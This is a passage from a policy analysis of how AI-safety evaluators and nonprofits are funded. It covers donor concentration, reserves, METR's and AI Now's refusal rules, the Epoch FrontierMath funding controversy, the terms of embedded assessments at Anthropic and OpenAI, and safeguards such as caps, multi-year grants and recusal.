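Income can also be erratic for reasons unrelated to share prices, as it has been at Redwood Research. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. Some of the drop in income may be due to accounting rules. American charities generally record the whole of an unconditional grant as income in the year the donor promises it, even if the payments are spread over several years, so recorded income can fall the next year even if no donor has left.

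Redwood had savings to draw on until 2025, when Coefficient granted it $36 million, about twelve times Redwood's 2024 spending. A smaller group may not last that long. The founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for AI safety work, asked Coefficient for $1 million and did not get it. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he used up his own savings while living on six-month grants. There is no sign that AI share prices were to blame in either case, but both cases are a reason to hold a reserve, whoever the donors are.

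A simple calculation gives the size of reserve that share-price risk alone would require. Suppose an evaluator has a yearly budget of $10 million, and 40 per cent of it, or $4 million, comes from people who hold one AI company's shares. The share price halves, and the donors pass on the fall in full by halving their gifts. The evaluator is then short of $2 million a year. To keep everyone employed for two years while it looks for other donors, it needs a reserve of $4 million, or nearly five months' spending. In general,

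reserve = B × s × f × p × n

where B is the yearly budget, s is the share of it that comes from these donors, f is the fall in the price, p is how much of the fall they pass on, and n is the number of years to cover.

| Assumption | Yearly gap | Reserve for two years |
|---|---|---|
| The example as given | $2 million | $4 million |
| The price falls by a quarter, as chip shares did | $1 million | $2 million |
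| Donors pass on only half the fall | $1 million | $2 million |
| These donors provide 70% of the budget | $3.5 million | $7 million |
| Donors stop giving until the price recovers | $4 million | $8 million |

The last row is more plausible than it looks, because someone who thinks the shares are temporarily cheap has a good reason to wait before giving them away. Donors who put shares into a donor-advised fund and sold them before the fall could keep giving as before, so it is worth asking donors whether they have done this.

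The reserve should not be held in the donated shares, because the evaluator would need $8 million worth of them before the fall to have $4 million after it. It can avoid this by selling the shares as soon as it receives them, although that may slightly offend a donor who believes in the company. If the evaluator saved $1 million a year, a tenth of its budget, it would take four years to build the reserve.

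Donations that rise and fall with AI share prices have one advantage. When AI companies prosper and build more powerful systems, evaluators have more to check, and donors can afford to pay for it. But if a serious AI accident made the shares fall, governments and journalists would want more from evaluators just when their donors felt poorer.

This kind of dependence gives most evaluators only a tiny direct incentive to soften criticism. If a critical report knocked 1 per cent off the company's share price, and the donors passed that on, the evaluator in the example would lose $40,000 a year, and few people would soften a report to avoid that. The donors would lose far more, since 1 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, and they might resent it. An organisation that wants to halt AI development has more to lose. If it succeeded, the share price might well halve, and with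 the same budget and donors it would lose $2 million a year.

### Pressure on critics who take no money

A company can also cause difficulties for organisations it has never funded. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure. As part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to several nonprofits that had criticised the plan. One recipient was Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI laws and had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Encode was supporting a California bill on AI safety at the time.

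OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had chosen to involve itself in the lawsuit on Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who owned a competing company. Kwon described such requests as a normal part of litigation. The suspicion had some basis, since Musk had funded the Future of Life Institute ten years earlier, and asking who funds a critic is much like asking who funds an evaluator. But Encode denied that Musk funded it, as did The Midas Project, a small watchdog that also received a subpoena. Messages to legislators about a bill also have little to do with whether Musk funded either group. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

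The subpoenas did not silence either group. Calvin's account, published in October 2025, attracted far more attention than Encode usually gets. But responding to the subpoenas took a lot of time and expensive legal advice, and Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said insurers became unwilling to cover the group. A critic that takes no company money may therefore need a reserve for legal fees as well as salaries. Publishing a full list of donors in advance would be a cheaper way to answer the question about funding, but a company could still ask for the messages.

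## Organisations that refuse AI company money

An organisation that wants to refuse AI company money has to decide whether to also refuse gifts from the company's engineers, its investors or a foundation that owns its shares. Organisations with similar worries have made different choices.

### METR's rule and how it changed

METR has never taken money from an AI company, but it used to be open to gifts from individual employees of those companies. Barnes wrote in her fundraising post that METR would exclude senior decision-makers and keep staff gifts below half of its funding. The post can be dated to 2025 because a reply congratulated METR on winning a grant "last year" from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and METR announced that grant in October 2024.

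The limit of half was far above the 10 or 15 per cent that worries financial auditors. If Anthropic's staff had supplied 45 per cent of METR's income and then stopped giving because a report offended them, METR would have had to make deep cuts or find new donors quickly.

METR has since changed its policy and now tells donors that it cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most advanced models. The change came between Barnes's post and December 2026, but METR's funding pages give neither a date nor a reason for it. They do say that independent funding helps keep METR's research accurate, but that was also true in 2025, so it doesn't explain the change.

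One plausible reason for the change is that gifts from company staff could now be much larger, and METR works more closely with the companies than before. By autumn 2026 METR had a team working inside Anthropic, whose employees owned a lot of stock and were looking for charities to support. Under the old rule, those employees could have become METR's largest source of income. The word "cannot" might also mean that a contract or another funder requires METR to refuse these gifts.

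The stricter rule also removes an awkward case under the old one, in which METR could have accepted an Anthropic employee's gift of shares, but Anthropic's matching gift would have been company money.

METR still accepts model access and free tokens. Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, so an evaluator that takes millions of dollars' worth of them is not really refusing payment. The objection is strongest for METR's general research and engineering, because METR could pay the normal price for tokens on released models, whereas only the developer can provide an unreleased one. METR calls the free tokens "significant" but does not give their value, so it is hard to say how much paying for them would cost.

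Many donors fund METR's work instead. METR's list includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute also contributes, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

### What METR asks of its staff

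A ban on donations does not address personal ties, such as when an evaluator's husband or former boss works for the company. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is meant to deal with these. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less because of the tie. Staff also record what the person contributed to the assessment, which is sensible because a conflict matters more in someone who wrote the conclusions than in someone who maintained the servers. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose any that remain in the relevant report.

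METR has to guess how an outsider would react, which is the weakness of this test. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. That is a reasonable answer, but a cautious outsider would also want to know when OpenAI first approached him.

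Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR. METR credited him in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist leaves out recent employment and so does not mention his old job. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

Gyges would hold METR to the standards of financial auditing, under which accountants generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Applying those standards strictly could leave METR short of evaluators. AI companies and safety officials point out that the research community is small, and that people from the companies are well suited to testing models. But Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would not automatically disqualify anyone and which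 METR could surely afford.

### AI Now's broader refusal

Since becoming independent in mid-2022, the AI Now Institute has taken no money from corporate donors, "including the tech industry we aim to hold accountable". The institute, founded in 2017, does policy research on commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies and those companies' lack of public accountability. It is less concerned than METR about losing control of AI, but it wants rules for many of the same companies.

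AI Now refuses money from all companies, so it does not have to decide which ones count as AI companies. That question gets harder as banks, retailers and carmakers build their own AI systems. Its income comes from foundations, which it lists. They generally do not tie their grants to particular projects, which gives them less chance to steer the research, although any of them could still decline to renew a grant. AI Now says it does not "currently" take corporate money, which leaves it room to change the policy.

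### One gift under both rules

If an Anthropic engineer put $1 million of shares into a donor-advised fund and asked the charity that runs it to send the money to METR, METR would have to refuse. The charity would make the payment, but at the direction of an AI company employee.

If the engineer chooses AI Now instead, its published rule does not prevent the gift, because neither the engineer nor the charity is a corporate donor. AI Now might well refuse the money anyway, given its purpose, but the rule would not require it to.

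The results in the table differ by donor. They are based on the public wording of each organisation's rule, and either organisation may be stricter in practice.

| Who gives the $1 million | METR | AI Now |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuses | Refuses |
| An Anthropic engineer, through a donor-advised fund | Refuses | May accept |
| The same engineer after leaving Anthropic, with the same shares | May accept | May accept |
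| A wealthy individual who invested early in Anthropic | May accept | May accept |
| The OpenAI Foundation | Unclear | May accept |
| A pooled fund that includes gifts from AI company staff and picks its own recipients | May accept | May accept |
| A supermarket chain | May accept | Refuses |

METR's rule is much better than AI Now's at excluding people who work for the companies METR assesses. AI Now's rule is better at excluding business in general, which suits AI Now because its criticism extends to corporate power. Neither rule excludes everyone who would profit if AI companies did well.

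### How money still gets through

An engineer who leaves Anthropic on Friday could give to METR on Monday, while still owning Anthropic shares and having the same friends at the company. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator that does accept gifts from AI company staff, explicitly counts donors as company employees only if they worked for the company when they gave. A waiting period like the one at PNAS would partly solve this problem. It might be better to ask whether the donor still owns shares, since a former employee who has sold them has much less to gain from a favourable report.

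A larger gap in METR's policy is that it allows money from investors in AI companies. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men were early investors in Anthropic. METR can accept a large grant from Tallinn even though it can't accept $50 from an Anthropic employee with a few thousand dollars' worth of shares.

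This distinction has some merit. Tallinn does not report to Anthropic's managers, and METR's staff do not work alongside him when they assess the company. He has also paid for protests against companies like Anthropic. But if the worry is that a donor could profit from a lenient report, METR's rule excludes many people with a small stake and admits some with a very large one.

METR could refuse money from anyone who directly owns more than a certain amount of stock in a company it assesses. It would need an exception for diversified funds, or it would have to turn away almost everyone with a pension. Even then, the rule would exclude some of the most generous donors in the field. METR would lose less funding if it disclosed donors' stakes instead. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1, which METR helped to write, lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR could publish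 any large stakes it knows about beside its donors' names and let readers decide how much they matter.

Foundations that own shares in AI companies are difficult to classify. Read literally, AI Now's rule would allow a grant from the OpenAI Foundation because the donor would be a foundation, which would be odd for an organisation that wants to hold OpenAI to account. METR's decision might depend on whether anyone who works for OpenAI had a say in the grant. Transluce counts an organisation as an AI developer if it is affiliated with one and largely the same people govern both, and it names the OpenAI Foundation as an example.

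Intermediaries can mix money from several sources, so a recipient may not know where its grant came from. METR accepts money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. If an AI company employee gave to one of these funds, the fund's managers, rather than the employee, would decide whether the money went to METR. METR has also received money from the AI Security Institute, and OpenAI contributes to the institute's Alignment Project. METR does not say which of the institute's programmes its money came from, and there is no sign that any of it was OpenAI's.

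Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes a larger sum, $10 million, from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested early in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Whether or not they did, METR's rule allowed it. If the $10 million is part of METR's recent $71 million in commitments, about a seventh of that total came through an intermediary from a funder with links to Anthropic.

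Small online gifts are a minor gap in how the rule is enforced. METR recommends giving through Every.org, which combines donations and passes them on in batches. METR warns donors about the rule beforehand but probably relies on them to obey it. Checking every donor's employer would hardly be worthwhile, because an engineer who ignored the warning and gave $100 would have no influence on METR's findings. It would be worth checking a gift of shares large enough to pay someone's salary.

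### What refusing costs

METR's hiring already depends on its fundraising, as Barnes wrote, and pay at AI companies has soared. METR wants to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies, because the companies' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how they trained the models. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which it has to fund without money from those companies. The companies can also offer shares that might make an employee rich, which a nonprofit can't match.

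So far METR has managed this well. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR credits donors with helping it hire researchers from leading doctoral programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. It still had only about 35 employees in September, according to Gyges, so $71 million is a lot for its size.

Transluce's income gives some idea of how much METR may be turning down. In 2025, Transluce received 32 per cent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees. If it had followed METR's present rule, it would have lost that 38 per cent unless other donors had replaced it. If staff gifts had come on top of METR's $71 million and made up the same share of the total, METR would have raised about $44 million more.

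That estimate of the cost is probably too high. Some of METR's donors may give precisely because it refuses company money, and others would have given less if Anthropic's staff had been funding it. METR is also unusually well known, so it can replace a donor more easily. The same rule could leave a new evaluator with six employees and one foundation grant unable to hire anyone else.

### Who should refuse

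Refusal makes most sense for organisations whose work depends on strangers' trust. In the earlier break-even example, a theory group could lose about five times as much credibility as an evaluator before the gift did more harm than good. A theory group that refused the money would therefore give up useful research to protect a reputation it needs much less than an evaluator does. The same is broadly true of a training programme, as long as the company has no say in what it teaches.

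Campaigners have an even easier decision than evaluators. A group that wants to halt AI development would look ridiculous taking money from Anthropic, and Anthropic is unlikely to offer any, so the group loses almost no funding by refusing company money. It could lose more by refusing gifts from individual staff, because an employee who privately wants a halt may be the sort of donor it hopes to find.

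Refusal may not earn an evaluator much trust. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing safety groups as too closely tied to the leading companies. METR refuses these companies' money, but its critics now point to friendships, marriages, tokens and investors. Taking the money would still give those critics a better argument, and METR would lose its simplest answer to them.

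The more serious objection is that evaluators as a group have the best reason to refuse company money but also need a lot of funding, because they must compete with the companies for staff. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support all the assessments the world needs. It proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. METR was able to raise $71 million, but most evaluators could not do the same. If independent managers chose the recipients, METR might be able to accept a grant from such a fund without breaking its rule on staff gifts, but it could no longer say that it had never taken money from AI companies.

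## Taking company money on conditions

An organisation that decides to take an AI company's money can negotiate the terms. Each of the usual safeguards addresses only one kind of harm.

| Safeguard | Harm it blocks | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers and contributors not knowing who paid | The influence itself |
| Cap on one donor's share | A donor closing the organisation by leaving | Fear of losing a smaller sum |
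| Unrestricted grant over several years | Steering through the choice of projects, and punishment next year | Worry about renewal |
| Written right to publish | A donor burying a report | Redactions, delays and topics that nobody proposes |
| Intermediary that picks recipients | A company rewarding friends or punishing a critic | The company refusing to refill the fund |
| Endowment paid once | A donor taking back its support | Hope of a second gift |
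| Recusal of staff with ties | Someone judging a spouse's employer | A conflict that everyone in the organisation shares |

Epoch AI found out how much these terms matter after it signed a contract with OpenAI that gave it too few of them.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring what AI models can do. The problems were new and unpublished, so no model could have seen them in training. According to Fortune (2025), existing models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved just over 25 per cent.

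That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work. One of Epoch's contractors then complained in a public forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors had not known who was paying or who would see the answers.

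Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that, until around the launch of o3, the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to much of the material. He thought in hindsight that Epoch should have refused to sign unless it could tell its contributors.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms in more detail. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. Epoch asked for this before the November announcement but got it only later,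 before the launch of o3.

The contract explains only part of the secrecy. Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, as long as it did not name the company, but it told only some of them.

OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Several people replied to Besiroglu that Epoch should get the promise in writing. Even a written promise would have left OpenAI an advantage, as *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out. A company could build ten versions of a model, run each on the problems and keep the one with the best score. It wouldn't have trained on the problems, but it would have used them to choose its product, which a competitor without access couldn't do. OpenAI staff denied that FrontierMath had guided the development of o3, but outsiders had no way to check.

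The 50 reserved problems were meant to provide a check. Besiroglu's apology described them as if they already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing them. The mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10 per cent. OpenAI had used an earlier version and probably more computing power, so the gap doesn't prove that the first score was wrong. Epoch could publish this awkward result about its funder because the contract, though otherwise poor, let it publish evaluations freely.

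Epoch AI still works for AI companies. It promised to tell future contributors about industry money and access to data before they start, and to disclose both to the public. It now lists its clients, who include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, although it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Before taking on a client it asks, among other things, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It tries to charge at least as much as an industry consultant would, to avoid subsidising the client. This makes the money payment for a service rather than a gift, but it raises the same worry that Epoch will try to please whoever pays.

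OpenAI appears on the 2026 list for a "FrontierMath Data Audit". This is probably the audit described in Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), which found errors in 42 per cent of the original problems. After Epoch corrected the errors, scores rose but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Anthropic's Fable 5 led on the hardest problems, so if OpenAI hoped to buy a lasting lead on the benchmark, it did not get one.

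### What readers can do with a disclosure

Disclosure would have spared Epoch most of its embarrassment. Mathematicians who objected to working for OpenAI could have declined, and journalists could have mentioned the connection when they reported the 25 per cent score. But OpenAI would still have had access to the problems, which its competitors lacked. Only a larger set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see would have removed that advantage.

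Kesselheim's experiment with doctors suggested that a funding label alone is a crude guide to a study's reliability. The details of the funding agreement are more useful. Knowing only that OpenAI funded a benchmark gives a reader reason for vague suspicion. If the reader also knows that OpenAI holds the answers to most of the problems, they can decide to distrust OpenAI's own scores and rely on Epoch's.

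The amount of money matters too. Epoch gives a figure for nearly every large donation but none for its work for companies, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI provides 2 per cent of Epoch's income or 20 per cent. One reader of the forum post estimated from job adverts that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

A disclosure also has to reach the people who use the result, most of whom will never visit a funders page. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) does this well by stating in its chart notes that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Anyone who checks the source of the figures will find the warning.

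### Who controls the report

A written right to publish is the most important protection for an evaluator, because without it a company can withhold an unwelcome report. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside assessors in late 2026 all include some version of this right.

Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and the use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. Anthropic kept what it described as a narrow right to require redactions.

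The first big report under these terms came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

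METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can see the conclusion but not much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public, which covers almost everything an evaluator learns by working inside a company. Anthropic could therefore decide how much of that to withhold.

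METR's earlier experience with OpenAI was easier. METR also agreed to redactions in its 2025 report on GPT-5, and Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that they did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. The redactions covered details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and the background to an interim report.

METR was able to state its main conclusions about risk despite the November redactions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the report alarmed people in the field, and some called for new regulation. But the same finding, that Anthropic was apparently improving its product twice as fast as before, may have pleased investors, who were about to be offered shares in the company. The report is therefore a weak test of whether Anthropic would tolerate one that was bad for business. METR's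 refusal of payment also matters more as a company removes more evidence.

OpenAI's agreements with its assessors are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four of them: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The table compares the terms of three agreements from late 2026.

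| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six weeks | Six people, four months |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Unclear |
| What the company can remove | Anything not already public | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
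| Further limits | None announced | No published results on internal-only models | No use of what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way |
| What the assessor can tell readers | That redactions happened, and whether findings depend on them | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |

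According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may publish results only on released models. The public will therefore see results only for models that outsiders can already test. The complete results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than giving them only to the managers who run the models, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

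Apollo's rule about conversations could also keep important information from being published. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records, or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

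If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might stop an engineer from passing on information. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

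Assessors have good reason to delay a report that describes a weakness criminals could exploit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. But if an assessor finds a model unsafe two weeks before its launch and waits six weeks to publish, customers will have used it for a month before they are warned. An agreement should therefore set a maximum delay.

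Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for these assessments. METR says it accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessments, which covers its work at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Accenture is the clearest case of a paid evaluator, since Anthropic pays it directly.

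### OpenAI's money for research on children

OpenAI attached promises about publication to a $2 million gift it announced in November 2026. The gift is for a research network that studies how AI affects children and how to protect them. The network belongs to an international coalition whose charter OpenAI signed at the Paris Peace Forum. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and that their findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive.

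The second promise, to publish every study, is the more unusual. Researchers can fully control their conclusions and still mislead the public if only the reassuring studies come out, as happened with drug trials. A duty to publish everything prevents that, provided somebody lists the studies when they begin, so that a missing one will be noticed.

The promises don't cover the choice of teams and questions. OpenAI named no researchers and did not say how the network would divide the money or when it would report. Part of the money is for tools to measure both the risks and the opportunities of AI for children, and the choice of measure can affect the result as much as the analysis does. OpenAI also plans to discuss with policymakers a proposed European law on children's use of technology, so it has a direct interest in what the network finds. The terms are good if the coalition chooses the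 teams without asking OpenAI. Otherwise, OpenAI could pick researchers whose views it already knows, even if it doesn't interfere with their work afterwards.

### Making it harder to punish a recipient

A cap limits how much damage a donor can do by leaving. If other donors give an organisation O, and it limits a company to a share c of its total income, the most it can accept is

O × c / (1 − c)

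An evaluator with $4 million from other donors and a cap of 15 per cent could accept about $706,000. If a company offered $1 million, the evaluator would have to turn down the other $294,000. With a cap of 10 per cent, it could accept $444,000.

The evaluator should apply the cap to all AI companies together. If it allowed each of five companies 15 per cent, they could provide three-quarters of its budget, and a slump in the industry might remove most of that at once. It should also count gifts from the companies' foundations and staff towards the cap.

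Most AI-risk organisations would be wrong to apply the same cap to every donor. By its own list, Epoch has received about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022 and $2.2 million from all its other large donors whose gifts have a stated value. With a cap of 15 per cent, it could have accepted only about $390,000 from Coefficient, which would have made it more independent but barely able to operate. Epoch doesn't rate Coefficient's products, so there is less reason for a strict cap on Coefficient's money than on money from donors that Epoch's work could embarrass.

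Even a strict cap on each donor's share of income would not have helped Barry Lynn at New America, where Google's gifts averaged about 3 per cent of 2016 income. A cap prevents a donor from closing the organisation by withdrawing its money, but a manager may still try hard to keep a donor who gives 3 per cent.

A grant over several years deals with part of that worry. If a company gives $1 million a year and decides each December whether to continue, a harsh report in October could cost the evaluator $1 million within three months. If the company commits to three years, the evaluator loses nothing over the report until the grant runs out. The pressure returns as the grant nears its end, so the company should decide on renewal at least a year in advance, which gives the evaluator time to find another donor. Ideally the company pays the whole sum at the start, because a nonprofit is unlikely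 to sue an AI company over a missed payment.

The grant should usually be unrestricted, as almost all the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are. A company that pays only for named projects can influence what an evaluator works on without interfering in its reports. An evaluator can't fully keep company money away from its assessments by spending it on something harmless, such as office rent, because the donations that used to pay the rent can then pay for assessments. The evaluator still has more money because of the company, and would lose it if the company left.

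An endowment protects the recipient's independence most. If investments earn 4 per cent a year after inflation, $25 million provides $1 million a year indefinitely, and the company can't withdraw it. But few companies would pay 25 years' worth of grants in advance to an organisation that might criticise them. A fund that provides $1 million a year for ten years and then runs out would need only about $8 million. As with a reserve, the recipient should sell any shares the company donates. The recipient may still hope for a second gift, and an evaluator that never has to raise money again could become complacent, with nobody in a position to object.

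### Pooled funds and their limits

An intermediary that pools several companies' money can weaken any one company's power to punish a critic. Suppose five AI companies each pay $2 million a year into a fund, and its managers give $1 million to an evaluator. The evaluator publishes a damning report on one of the companies, which stops contributing. If the managers cut every grant by a fifth, the evaluator loses $200,000. If the company had been paying the evaluator directly, it could have taken away the full $1 million. A company that leaves the fund would also have to explain why it had cut the money of many other groups that had done nothing to annoy it.

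But the fund itself has lost $2 million, twice what it gave the evaluator. Managers who foresee this loss may decide that funding the evaluator isn't worth it, and they can reject it without admitting why, since every fund rejects good applicants. The pool has shifted the company's pressure from the evaluator to the managers.

The managers also need protection. The companies could commit their payments several years ahead, under a formula that removes any annual decision, and have no power to dismiss anyone. Even an irrevocable trust fails if the donor can let the money run out, which is the weakness in Meta's arrangement with its Oversight Board. The agreement should also name a successor in case the intermediary closes. The AI Safety Fund apparently had no independent successor, since its management passed to the companies' own association when the Meridian Institute closed. A compulsory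 levy would stop companies from choosing whether to replenish the fund, but no AI company has to pay one yet.

An intermediary can also make an organisation's income look more varied than it is. Epoch lists $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. The fund attributes $104,000 of this to Jaan Tallinn and $542,000 to Dustin Moskovitz, whose family provides most of Coefficient's money. Most of the money from this seemingly separate funder therefore came from the same fortune that supports Coefficient. Readers can discover this only because the fund names the donor behind each grant.

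That openness lets a recipient know exactly who paid, and therefore whom to avoid offending. A pool of AI companies could instead publish what each company contributes and what each recipient gets, without showing which company's money went to which recipient. Readers would know that the money came from the industry, but no recipient would have a particular patron. This works only if the companies attach no preferences to their cash. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors state priorities that guide its assessors, although the assessors may choose applicants outside those priorities and sometimes do.

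### When to take people off the job

Recusal keeps a person with a conflict of interest away from the decisions it might affect. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* gives a simple version. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company but may write about its competitors if the article discloses the tie. Friendships don't count as conflicts of interest. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover or in funds that specialise in AI, but they may own broad index funds.

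An evaluator could adopt most of these rules immediately. It would need to be stricter about competitors, since a staff member married to an Anthropic employee could benefit almost as much from a harsh report on OpenAI as from a kind one on Anthropic. It would also have to decide whether friendships require recusal, since they matter more in a field where evaluators and engineers share offices. Under the auditing standards that Gyges favours, all of METR might have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. Recusal works when a few people have ties and others can replace them, so it can't address a grant that pays part of everyone's salary.

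The organisation's own investments also need attention. Epoch puts part of its funds into chip and AI stocks, and argues that the gains give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. This is a sensible way to insure its budget, but Epoch also tests AI models, and Anthropic's stated standard is that an evaluator should own no equity in a company it evaluates. If Epoch excluded the companies it tests from its investments, it would keep some of the insurance and avoid this objection.

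OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work inside the company, and it can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. It could fairly exclude someone who owns shares in a competitor, but it could also use this power to exclude an assessor who has often criticised it. An independent lawyer could check for conflicts instead, leaving only the security checks to OpenAI.

### Sample terms

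The terms below would suit an evaluator and a training programme that have each decided to accept money from AI companies. The exact numbers are matters of judgement.

| Term | Evaluator | Training programme |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Through a pool of at least three companies, whose managers they can't dismiss | Directly from the company |
| Limit | 15% of income from all AI companies, their foundations and staff | One-third of income from the same sources |
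| Length | Three years, paid at the start, with a decision on renewal a year before the end | Long enough to finish training everyone it has admitted |
| Purpose | Unrestricted | May be for student grants or teaching costs |
| Control | Company sees a report 14 days early, may redact only trade secrets and dangerous details, and may delay it by at most 30 days | Company has no say over teaching or admissions |
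| Disclosure | Full agreement online before work starts, with the donor's name on every report | Donor, amount and main terms on the website and application form |
| Staff | Nobody assesses a company if they or their partner own its shares, work there or have done so in the past four years | Teachers and mentors state their employer |

The limit is low so that the evaluator can lose the money without becoming cautious. Losing 15 per cent would mean cutting roughly one post in seven, which is painful but survivable. If the company offers more money in exchange for weaker publication rights, the evaluator should take the smaller grant, because it can find another donor later but can't easily undo the damage of being barred from publishing a report.

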